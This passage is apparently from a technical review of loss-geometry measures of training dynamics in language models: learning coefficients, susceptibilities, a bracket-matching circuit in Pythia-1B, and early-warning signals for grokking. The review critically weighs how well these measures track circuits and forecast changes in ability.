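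Hoogland and colleagues also tracked a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns to infer a linear relation from examples in its prompt. The coefficient again divided training into five stages. Two common statistics of the Hessian, its trace and its largest eigenvalues, showed only one of the four boundaries between stages. This is the most direct evidence that the coefficient can detect changes that simpler measures of curvature miss.

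The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The stage boundaries depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much smoothing is applied, and how flat a stretch of the curve must be to count as level. Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then looked for changes in many measures. At least one measure is likely to change during a long stage wherever the boundaries are placed, and they did not compare their stages with randomly placed boundaries.

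The coefficient also fell during LM3 and for much of the smaller transformer's training. The Bayesian example explains rises, but no theory yet explains these falls. In the smaller transformer, many normalisation weights dropped to zero at the same time, so the outputs no longer depended on some of the other weights. Hoogland and colleagues think this accounts for part of the fall.

The coefficient detected changes as they happened but gave no advance warning. The heads of the later induction circuit began to read each other's output during LM2, before their attention patterns changed, but Hoogland and colleagues learned this from the heads' weights, not from the coefficient. They also say that no causal link between the coefficient and the model's abilities has been established yet, so the coefficient does not yet meet Nanda and colleagues' definition of a progress measure.

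### One coefficient for each head

A curve for the whole model doesn't show which ability is forming, so Hoogland and colleagues could name their stages only because they already had measures for bigrams, positions and induction heads. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) made the measurement more specific in two ways. They let the sampler change only one head's weights, which gives a coefficient for that head, and they measured the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

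In the same two-layer model, the curves for the 16 heads began alike and then separated. A standard clustering program sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' types: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. Multigrams are common token sequences that may have gaps. In the second layer, heads that follow a short rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had low coefficients. Multigram heads had higher coefficients the more sequences they had memorised. Much of the information about each head's type came from how its curve changed during training, and Wang and colleagues could not have sorted the heads confidently from their final values alone.

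Code repeats names and syntax, so induction heads should matter more on code than on ordinary text, and heads that memorise phrases from ordinary prose should matter less. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on code and found that both predictions held. The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but 1.6 had a clearly higher one on code. When each head was ablated, the model's predictions that worsened most without 1.6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without 1.7.

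They also used the method to find a circuit that no one had described. They reasoned that a two-layer model first memorises simple multigrams in each layer separately and later reorganises to handle harder ones. To look for this change, they measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer model, which can produce only simple patterns. From LM3 onwards, the first layer's multigram heads lost much of their information about these patterns, even though ablation showed they were still important for multigrams.

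Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads had started to pass information to the second layer. They used path patching to test this on head 1.5, which matches closing brackets to opening ones. Cutting it off from the first layer's multigram heads hurt its predictions for nested brackets, and the damage appeared at the point in training where the coefficients had suggested a change. For brackets that were not nested, the same cut had little effect by the end of training. A measure with no built-in task should help in this way, by leading researchers to a hypothesis that they can then confirm. People still had to choose the one-layer model as a probe and notice the bracket matching.

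### Susceptibilities

Choosing a separate data set for every possible ability is slow. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure called susceptibility that covers many kinds of text at once. It describes how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of something, such as legal text or one particular token after a particular context. No retraining is necessary, because the response equals a covariance over the sampled weights. For a head and a token,

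susceptibility = −Cov(rise in overall loss when the head changes, token's loss − overall loss).

Suppose three sampled changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the token's loss exceeds the overall loss by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The two quantities rise together, so their covariance is positive (0.013) and the susceptibility is −0.013. Changes to the head that raise the overall loss raise this token's loss even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head hinders that prediction, which they call suppression. In practice they first subtract each head's average, so the signs are relative to other tokens.

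Baker and colleagues calculated these values for 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, again in the two-layer model. They arranged the values in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation. One pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separates tokens that nearly all heads express from tokens that nearly all heads suppress. The differences between heads are in the small remaining variation, which was enough to separate the induction heads from the multigram heads.

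Susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in a token's loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that the measure contains new information. It could also mean that "expression" and "suppression" poorly describe what a head does for a single prediction. Determining which interpretation is right would require an intervention.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses susceptibilities to track the model's development. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The program UMAP places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together on a map. The researchers coloured the tokens by type, such as the start of a word, the end of a word, a number or part of a repeated sequence.

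At step 900, the types were mostly mixed. They separated fastest between steps 900 and 9,000, and the repeated sequences moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. Spaces, line breaks and similar tokens also split off from the main body on the map. The researchers named this group the "spacing fin" and traced it to a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. Models trained from three other random seeds developed similar maps.

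UMAP can distort distances and densities, so *Embryology of a Language Model* relies only on large patterns that are also present in the original 16 dimensions. People still defined the token types and recognised the fin, but they did not have to suspect a space-counting mechanism before making the map. A circuit search would have needed prompts designed to activate that mechanism.

### From 3 million parameters to 9 billion

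The language-model stages, the coefficients for single heads and the first susceptibility maps all come from one small architecture without MLP layers, and largely from one group of researchers at Timaeus and its collaborators. It is therefore important to test these results on larger models.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculated 780,000 lists of susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, an ordinary transformer with 14 million parameters. The lists formed clusters for hundreds of patterns, including words that begin sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. This structure persisted in larger models.

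According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have since applied the coefficient and related susceptibility methods to much bigger networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) connects the coefficient with how far a model can be compressed, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet, 2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce bias in a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores another model's answers during training.

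These applications show that the sampling can run on models of useful size. For the two-layer model, estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint took about 200 GPU-hours with 20 chains per checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues later used fewer chains and could estimate it across a whole training run in about two hours on Google's TPU chips. They found that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the size of the full Hessian grows with the square of that number.

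Ji and colleagues object that work at this scale had not compared the coefficient with a mechanism found by other means. They made this comparison using a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B.

### Whether the sampler measures the local shape

Researchers have to tune the sampler before using it to estimate the learning coefficient. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler's settings needed tuning just to be numerically stable. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings suited to the end of training could make estimates diverge at earlier checkpoints. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that the sampler has no theoretical guarantee of converging, so it is hard to tell whether it has converged without a known answer to compare against.

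Defenders of the method reply that comparisons matter more than exact values. Lau and colleagues keep the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison, and Wang and colleagues believe that their heads' coefficients are in the correct order even if the values are wrong. This is reasonable for large differences between similar heads, but the formula for quadratic losses shows that the order can also be wrong. Suppose one head has ten directions with a curvature of 1 and another has four with a curvature of 100. Their true coefficients are 5 and 2. With *n*β = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimates are about 0.9 and 1.9, which reverses the order.

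Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the checkpoint. A pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected almost nothing but the pull. Estimates from the distant samples may still track training usefully, but they do not measure the local shape of the loss. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only samples that preserve the model's predictions.

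Real checkpoints also raise a problem that better sampling cannot solve. The theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is not at one. Suppose the loss is ½(*u* − *b*)², which has its minimum at *b*, and the checkpoint is at 0. If *n*β and γ are both 10, the estimate is 0.25 − 3.75*b*². When *b* is 0.5, the estimate is −0.69, although a true coefficient can never be negative. The estimate is negative because it is based on the average rise in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled weights, and here the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the checkpoint.

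Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report stable curves throughout training once the pull was strong enough. They suggest that the estimate may describe some other landscape in which the current weights are at a critical point, but they leave this open. A stronger pull also moves the estimate further from the ideal count of directions. The curves can still be informative, but the theorems about λ do not automatically apply to them.

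Ji and colleagues replace the loss with the KL divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered network. The divergence is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The resulting coefficient measures how tightly the weights determine the model's current predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

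## Whether loss geometry follows a circuit in a billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues compared the learning coefficient and related measures with a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. They expected components that do more of a computation to have larger effects when ablated and weights with less freedom to change. If so, researchers could use loss geometry to find when and where a mechanism forms before working out what it is.

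### The bracket circuit

Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints and 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The task is to close nested brackets of up to four types. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only correct closing bracket is "}". A program can solve this with a stack, which is a list of the brackets that are still open. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last entry at each closing bracket. Researchers can therefore calculate what the list contains at every position and look for the same information inside the model.

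At the final checkpoint, the model's top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the positions where the next token is a closing bracket. This understates its ability, because 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues found the circuit by intervention alone. They set each component's output to zero in turn, then started from an ablated model and restored components until the model recovered 80% of the logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. After further tests, including path patching, they assigned roles to 26 components.

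| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Read the current token | The MLP layer and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLP layers of layers 1 to 5, and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Find which bracket to close | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Choose the matching closing bracket | The MLP layer of layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | The MLP layers of layers 13 to 15 |

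The best evidence for these roles comes from removing the stack. They found 24 directions in the activations that represent which brackets are open, and removed them from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is still incomplete, because the model retained 76% of its logit difference when, in 24 components, they kept only the directions they had identified.

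The circuit also changed during training. On a version of the task with two types of bracket, removing head 7.4 lowered the logit difference by 0.28 at step 1,000 but slightly raised it at the end of training. Removing head 7.2 had almost no effect at step 1,000 but lowered the difference by 0.22 at the end. A geometric measure that follows the circuit should detect such changes.

### Replacing the sampler

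In Pythia-1B, the standard sampler's random noise overwhelmed everything else. With a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 160 steps add up to a random change of about √(160 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.063 per weight, which is larger than a typical weight. In one run on the whole model, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampler was mostly measuring networks that no longer worked.

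The usual software's standard settings pull the weights more strongly towards the checkpoint, but the weights still moved by three to seven times their typical size. None of the 48 chains ended with predictions close to the checkpoint's. At the smaller of two step sizes, the steps also trained the model on the brackets, so the loss fell below its starting value and most estimates were negative. Limiting the movement to 5% of the weights' typical size would take a pull of about 700,000 instead of the standard 100, and the loss would then have little effect on the steps.

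Ji and colleagues instead drew random changes to one component at a time and checked each one. A change counted only if it met four conditions:

- the KL divergence from the original predictions was at most 0.02
- the loss changed by at most 0.1
- accuracy changed by at most two percentage points
- no set of weights moved by more than half its typical size

They also applied the first three conditions at half and a quarter of the change. For 33 components, they tested 128 random directions and their opposites at every checkpoint. All 256 draws passed in 99.96% of cases when the changes were 2.5% of the typical weight size, but in only 52% of cases when the changes were 20%.

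### Adding up curvature or counting directions

The second derivatives of the loss used here, the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, form the Fisher information. This matrix measures how strongly small changes of the weights in each direction change the predictions. Added up over all directions, the formula for quadratic losses depends only on the curvatures μᵢ and a single scale *s*:

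*q* = ½ Σᵢ *s*μᵢ / (1 + *s*μᵢ).

The scale is the inverse temperature times the squared size of the random changes. Suppose a component has three directions with curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0. At a scale of 100, they contribute 100/101, 1/2 and 0, so the estimate is half their sum, or about 0.75.

At a scale of 0.01, the estimate is about ½ × 0.01 × (1 + 0.01), which is proportional to the sum of the curvatures and depends almost entirely on the steepest direction. At a scale of 10,000, it is 0.995, close to half the number of directions that have any curvature. The same formula therefore adds up curvature at small scales and counts constrained directions at large ones. From it and related calculations, Ji and colleagues obtained four measures for each component:

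- **The Fisher trace** is half the sum of all the curvatures.
- **The count** is the estimate at a scale of one million, where every direction with a curvature well above one millionth contributes about ½.
- **The gain Fisher** is the curvature along a single change, which scales the component's whole output up or down.
- **The quartic coefficient** describes how far the loss departs from a parabola as the changes get larger.

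In the real model the count never levelled off. Around a scale of one million, a tenfold increase in scale still multiplied it by about four, because the curvatures shrink gradually with no gap between constrained and free directions. The count therefore depends on an arbitrary cut-off and is not the theoretical coefficient, which is the limit at an infinite scale. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026), which corrects another estimator for noise, also notes that the link to the theoretical coefficient depends on scale and sampling.

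Singular learning theory matters most where the loss is not quadratic, as with the loss *u*⁴. But where the predictions held, the correction for non-quadratic loss was only about 0.03% of the estimate at a scale of 10,000. The estimate depended almost entirely on the Fisher information, which researchers already used to judge which weights matter. This removes much of the practical reason to prefer the coefficient to ordinary curvature in this model, though it does not refute the theory, which concerns the limit.

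### How well each measure followed the circuit

To test the measures, Ji and colleagues asked whether a component's geometry and its causal effect changed at the same points in training. They measured the causal effect as the KL divergence from setting the component's output to zero. They then calculated rank correlations between the changes in geometry and in causal effect from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median over components. The last column replaces each component's own causal effect with the median effect across the model.

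| Measure | Own effect, all 144 components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Median effect across the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace correlates almost as well with the typical component's effect as with that component's own effect, so it mostly follows a trend shared by the whole model. A smaller part is specific to the component, since pairing the trace with the effect of another component chosen at random gives a correlation of only 0.26. The result held on a fresh batch of strings, where the correlation for the same 33 components was again 0.55.

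A component's trace can change because of weights elsewhere in the network. To find the source of the changes, the researchers built hybrid networks with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its trace. Earlier layers accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44%. Someone who saw a head's trace rise could easily conclude that the head was learning something when only its input had changed.

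The count is much more specific to each component, but it fails inside the circuit, where a progress measure is most needed. Its correlation with the causal effect was 0.47 across the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows in importance mainly along directions that the data already constrain. The count can rise when a new constraint appears, but it barely changes when an existing one gets stronger. For example, if a curvature rises from 1 to 10 at a scale of 100, its contribution to the trace grows tenfold, while its contribution to the estimate goes from 0.495 to 0.4995.

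The quartic coefficient was not useful either, since its correlation for all components was −0.07. It did correlate with the discarded sampler's results (0.50), which suggests that those results reflected the shape of the loss far from the checkpoint.

That sampler had one apparent success that none of the local measures shared. Its estimates correlated with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket (0.46 after adjustments). But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so although the two curves have a similar overall shape, there is little sign that they move at the same time.

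### Why the best match is close to an ablation

The gain Fisher's correlation of 0.97 is weaker support for geometry than it looks, because the gain Fisher measures the effect of a small version of the same intervention. If *F* is the gain Fisher, multiplying a component's output by 1 + *g* changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½*g*²*F* when *g* is small. Reducing the output by 5% means *g* = −0.05, and the correlation with the effect of that reduction was 1.00. Setting the output to zero is the same kind of scaling, with *g* = −1.

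So the result mainly shows that a very small ablation predicts a complete one. This is still useful because a complete ablation can push a network into states it never normally reaches. But the Fisher trace adds almost nothing once the gain Fisher is known, as its correlation with the causal effect drops from 0.51 to 0.07. Ji and colleagues argue that the gain Fisher is better because it needs no replacement value. That advantage seems small, because shrinking an output towards zero already uses zero as the replacement.

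Measures for single components miss redundancy, just as single ablations do. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads of layer 0 together lowered the logit difference by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03).

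Measuring components in pairs helped only a little. For 43 pairs of circuit components, the researchers measured how much scaling one component's output changed the response to scaling the other's, leaving out whatever the Fisher information already explained. On three new batches of strings, this measurement correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the interaction seen when both components were ablated, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The difference is consistent but too small to identify which components work together.

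### Natural text and the choice of units

At the final checkpoint, the researchers also ranked all 144 components twice, once by a direct estimate of the coefficient and once by causal effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on the synthetic strings. On brackets in natural text it was only 0.16, and −0.18 for attention heads alone.

They had not identified a circuit on natural text, so part of the gap might reflect a different mechanism. The stack directions still mattered there, since removing them lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. The natural text also contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings.

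Neither explanation is sufficient, because scaling the random weight changes differently raised the correlation on the same 177 brackets to 0.56. The main analysis scaled each change to the typical size of the weights it affected. The alternative changed every weight by the same absolute amount, about 0.001, and also raised the correlation on synthetic data from 0.64 to 0.86. The disagreement on natural text persisted when the researchers reduced outputs by just 1%, so the severity of full ablation is not the cause. A head has about two million weights, and the estimate combines curvature over all their directions, while an ablation moves the output along only one. The choice of scaling changes how much each direction contributes to the estimate.

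This is a serious problem for anyone without a circuit to check against. The alternative units look better here, but we can see that only because Ji and colleagues could compare both versions with the ablations. The theoretical coefficient avoids the problem because rescaling the weights doesn't change it, but the estimates at practical scales still have the problem.

The choice of units can change the direction of a curve. With units fixed at the final checkpoint, the Fisher trace of head 14.1 fell from 0.048 at the start to 0.018 at step 2,000, then rose to 0.050 at the end. With units based on the current weights, it rose throughout, from 0.001 to 0.003 to 0.050. Ji and colleagues prefer fixed units because a change of a given size then means the same thing at every checkpoint. That is reasonable, but the initial fall, which occurred in every component, does not by itself show that the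 model became less constrained.

### Finding a circuit from geometry alone

The study does not try to find the bracket circuit from loss geometry, and its results suggest that this would be hard. Researchers could use the Fisher trace to identify a period when causal effects are changing across the model. They could then use the gain Fisher to rank the components, although a round of small ablations would give the same ranking. Neither measure would show that one group of components updates a stack and another reads it.

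The measurements also depend partly on the task. They require no algorithm or correct answers, because the model's own predictions serve as the reference. But Ji and colleagues calculated them on bracket strings, only at positions where the next token was a closing bracket. Someone who did not already suspect that the model was learning to match brackets would not have chosen those positions.

In a test on 20 small networks, loss geometry did not help to group the parts of known mechanisms. Mayner at Goodfire, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, took networks that an earlier method had already split into simple pieces and tried to sort the pieces into those mechanisms, with a score of 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs scored 0.99, while grouping them by the similarity of their Fisher information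 scored −0.01.

Two related geometric methods also did worse than this simpler grouping in a language model with 67 million parameters. In a test of completing brackets and other delimiters, ablating the simpler method's groups lowered the log probability of the right token by 7.4 and 8.3 more than ablating the geometric groups did. Fisher similarity did better on 27 artificial examples, scoring 0.36, but the simpler method had no usable signal there. These results make geometry a less promising way to assemble a circuit. They do not contradict Ji and colleagues, who measure the size of each component's curvature, whereas Mayner compares pieces with each other.

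All the evidence in the bracket study comes from one training run of one model, and no reply or replication seems to have appeared so far. A second test would need another circuit found without using loss geometry. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows one candidate, a circuit for subject-verb agreement, across checkpoints of the same model, Pythia-1B.

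## Predicting a change in ability before it happens

The claim that a measure predicts a change in ability can mean three things. The weakest is hindsight, where researchers find after the run that the measure moved before test accuracy did. A stronger claim is that the measure works as an alarm, so that someone who knows only what has happened so far in the run can tell that generalisation is coming. The strongest is that it provides a forecast of when generalisation will happen. Restricted loss, excluded loss, and Lin and Wang's pulses of weight decay support only the hindsight claim, because they all depend on the outcome of training. Clauw and colleagues only suggested that an early peak in synergy might serve as a sign.

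A fair test of an alarm has four parts:

- Researchers fix the measure and its threshold before they look at the runs that will judge it.
- The runs include networks that never generalise, and researchers report how often the alarm goes off in those.
- Some of the tasks played no part in designing the alarm.
- The alarm has to beat a trivial rival, such as a clock that goes off at the same step in every run.

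Failed runs matter because an alarm that goes off before every success is useless if it also goes off in every failed run. In Lin and Wang's parity task, 177 of 1,000 networks learned the rule, so an alarm that went off early in all 1,000 would have been wrong 82% of the time.

### An alarm based on the order of training steps

Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes the commutator defect as an alarm. It measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Take a step on one random batch of training data, A, and then a step on another, B. Go back to the start, take the steps in the opposite order, and compare the resulting weights:

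*D* = ‖θ(AB) − θ(BA)‖ / (‖η*g*(A)‖ · ‖η*g*(B)‖)

Here θ(AB) is the list of weights after A and then B, *g*(A) and *g*(B) are the two gradients at the start, and η is the step size. If the loss has no curvature, the order makes no difference and *D* is 0.

Suppose a network has a single weight *u* at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the losses on batches A and B are ½(*u* − 1)² and ½(*u* + 1)². Training on A then B moves *u* to −0.01, and training on B then A moves it to 0.01. The gap is 0.02 and each first step has length 0.1, so the defect is *D* = 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2. If the two minima move from 1 and −1 to 0.1 and −0.1, the curvature stays the same but *D* rises to 20, because the gap shrinks by a factor of 10 and the denominator by a factor of 100. So a rising defect, which Xu reads as growing curvature, can also come from smaller gradients.

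The alarm goes off when the median of several measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. Each measurement takes four forward and backward passes and needs only training data. Xu (2026) introduced this rule in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, using six arithmetic operations modulo 97. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* applies it unchanged to two new tasks. One is SCAN, in which a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. In the other, the network is trained on just 50 sequences of brackets to predict how many brackets are still open at each position.

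Xu fitted the lead time between the alarm and generalisation as a power of the time *t* at which the network generalised: lead = *C* × *t*^α. If α is above 1, the lead time is a larger fraction of *t* in slower runs.

| Task | Runs in the fit | Exponent α | Lead at the slowest learning rate, as a share of *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 97 | 43 | 1.27 | 95% |
| SCAN | 11 | 1.18 | 97% |
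| Bracket depth | 14 | 1.13 | 96% |

### How the alarm does on a fair test

The alarm does well on two of the four requirements. Xu kept the same threshold for the new tasks, which differ from arithmetic in their data and in the type of transformer. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised, and in 14 or 15 of the 15 runs on brackets (the paper gives both figures). A rival measure, the share of the weights' movement that lies along one main direction, failed on SCAN, where it is still rising after generalisation. On arithmetic and brackets it starts to fall before generalisation.

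The alarm gave weaker results on arithmetic, where it was designed. Four of the six operations generalised at all six learning rates. With three random seeds for each combination, that makes 72 runs, but only 43 had a detectable alarm and could be included in the fit. At high learning rates, memorising and generalising overlapped, which left little time for a warning.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Models trained on the other two operations, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*, never generalised, but their defect rose to between 30 and 50 times its starting value, far above the tenfold threshold. The defect in successful runs eventually rose above 500 times its starting value, but early in training the two groups looked alike. Xu acknowledges this and calls the rise necessary but not sufficient. The later paper still reports "no false positives" among six control runs on SCAN and brackets.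 Xu means that none of the controls generalised, which doesn't show whether any of them triggered the alarm.

An alarm that always goes off at the same step would produce similar exponents, so the exponents do not show that the commutator defect is a better alarm. If the alarm is fixed at step 1,000, a run that generalises at step 2,000 gets 1,000 steps of warning and one that generalises at step 20,000 gets 19,000. The lead grows 19-fold while *t* grows tenfold, so any alarm that goes off at roughly the same step in every run produces an exponent above 1. For the 11 SCAN runs in the fit, an alarm fixed at step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and explains 98.5% of the variation (on logarithmic scales), compared with 1.18 and 99.0% for the commutator defect. The fixed alarm would also have gone off before the twelfth run generalised, while the defect gave no advance warning for that run.

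The formula fails as a forecast. For SCAN it is lead = 0.149 × *t*^1.18, where *t* is the step at which the run generalises, so an alarm at step 1,000 fits generalisation at either about step 2,600 or about step 33,000. The three runs with an alarm at that step generalised at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. They had different learning rates, but knowing the rate would not have been enough, because two runs with the same rate both had an alarm at step 1,500 and generalised at steps 4,000 and 16,000. For any run that generalises after about step 39,000, the formula puts the alarm before the start of training.

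The amount of warning also depends on what counts as generalising. The main analysis requires at least 98% accuracy on three tests in a row, which gives an average lead of about 4,700 steps on brackets at a learning rate of 0.001. Another analysis in the same paper uses the same seeds and learning rate but only requires accuracy to reach 95% once, which reduces the average lead to 800 steps. On SCAN, the average lead drops from about 5,800 steps to 2,000.

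Xu also tested whether the defect plays a causal role. On arithmetic, pushing the weights in the directions that make up the defect did not speed up generalisation. On brackets, one such push cut the time to generalise from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, but on SCAN it prevented generalisation within the training budget. Limiting the weights' movement to a few main directions delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. Full-strength limits are poor evidence, because on arithmetic 16 random directions blocked generalisation just as completely. At partial strength, limits using the main directions delayed generalisation much more than limits using random ones, which had almost no effect.

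A related measure separates successes from failures better. It finds the main directions shared by the most recent weight updates and computes the gap in strength between the second and third strongest. On arithmetic, this gap shrank before generalisation in all 12 successful runs, by a factor of 40 on average. It shrank in only one of 12 controls, and that network unexpectedly generalised at step 41,700. But the controls had no weight decay, so the measure may only be detecting weight decay. A better comparison would include the two operations that fail even with weight decay.

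### Waiting times from free energy

A forecast needs a quantity that sets the waiting time. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* looks for one in free energy, which is roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, the same combination of loss and learning coefficient that decides between solutions in Bayesian inference. The paper borrows an idea from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Its hypothesis is that the number of steps *r* between memorising and generalising follows

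*r* ∝ exp(β Δ*F*),

where Δ*F* is the free energy before the change minus the free energy after it, and β depends on settings such as the learning rate.

The main test used 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, of which 168 generalised. A line fitted to the logarithm of the waiting time against Δ*F* sloped downward, but its *R*² was low. The paper counts the downward slope as support for the hypothesis, but the printed formula implies an upward slope when β is positive, so it is unclear whether the result supports it.

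A second test used 60 tiny networks that squeeze several features into a few dimensions and rearrange them abruptly during training. The line sloped upwards in this test, but downwards with a cruder way of detecting the rearrangements. The paper calls the test inconclusive.

Even a close fit would not have been a forecast, because calculating Δ*F* requires the free energy after the change. The comparison with chemistry also suggests using a different quantity, since a reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on their difference in free energy. The paper leaves estimating that barrier to future work. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that did not generalise in time, although a theory of waiting times should explain those too.

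### Routing inside a 7-billion-parameter model

Large language models usually train on most of their text only once, so they have no long period of repetition in which to grok. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for similarly delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues wanted to use these routing choices on training text to monitor generalisation without a test set.

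They studied mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry, with 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions for each. A text counted as memorised from the point where its loss was low and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They then computed two measures on memorised texts:

1. **Pathway distance.** For each text, list the experts in every layer that together receive 70% of the routing weight, in order of importance. The distance between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other. Turning 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one deletion.
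2. **Pathway consistency.** Each expert has a vector in the router. Average these vectors within a layer, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, and compare the averages of neighbouring layers. The measure describes how smoothly the routing changes from layer to layer.

After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, the distances between texts on the same subject kept falling, so related texts came to share more of their route. Distances between mathematics and code showed no such trend, which suggests the change was not a general drift in the router.

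Both measures correlated strongly with test accuracy across checkpoints. Across the four subjects, the correlations for distance ranged from −0.93 to −0.98 and those for consistency from 0.92 to 0.99. Training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, and validation loss, measured on separate texts, from −0.58 to 0.55. (The formula for consistency gives *lower* values for smoother routing, while the correlations treat higher values as smoother, so the sign depends on which part of the paper one follows.)

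These correlations rest on very few points. Li and colleagues included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise, and their rank correlations for mathematics match what four checkpoints would give. Almost anything that changes steadily in one direction, including the number of training steps, will correlate strongly with accuracy over such a stretch. The comparison with loss does not rule out this explanation, because the loss had already levelled off.

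Researchers also could not have computed the measures in this form during training, because the definition of a memorised text uses the loss at the final checkpoint. Each correlation compares routing and accuracy at the same checkpoint, so routing could at best replace a test of current accuracy, and only in models that have routers.

The evidence for grokking itself is also weaker than it looks. To show delayed jumps in accuracy, Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly, then matched each group to training texts on similar subjects. Grouping questions this way guarantees that each group's accuracy jumps at its checkpoint. The model also reads most texts only once, so a text can count as "memorised" under their definition before the model has trained on it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the early phase quite unlike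 memorisation in small networks.

### A common order, but no common timetable

If all language models learned things in the same order, researchers could at least forecast what a model would learn next. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found such an order in how models assign probabilities to words. They examined 1,418 checkpoints from models including transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention.

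At each checkpoint, they predicted the model's log probability for a word from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the context. The weights on these quantities showed three phases:

1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply, and so does the weight on similarity of meaning.
2. The weight on word frequency falls while the weight on five-word sequences rises.
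3. The weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

The order was the same in every model, and different random seeds gave almost identical curves. This order matches the first two stages that Hoogland and colleagues saw in their two-layer model, which learned pairs of tokens before longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues tested Mamba and RWKV only at sizes of 130 to 169 million parameters, with about 2 billion training tokens, so the claim about architectures is much better supported for small models than for large ones.

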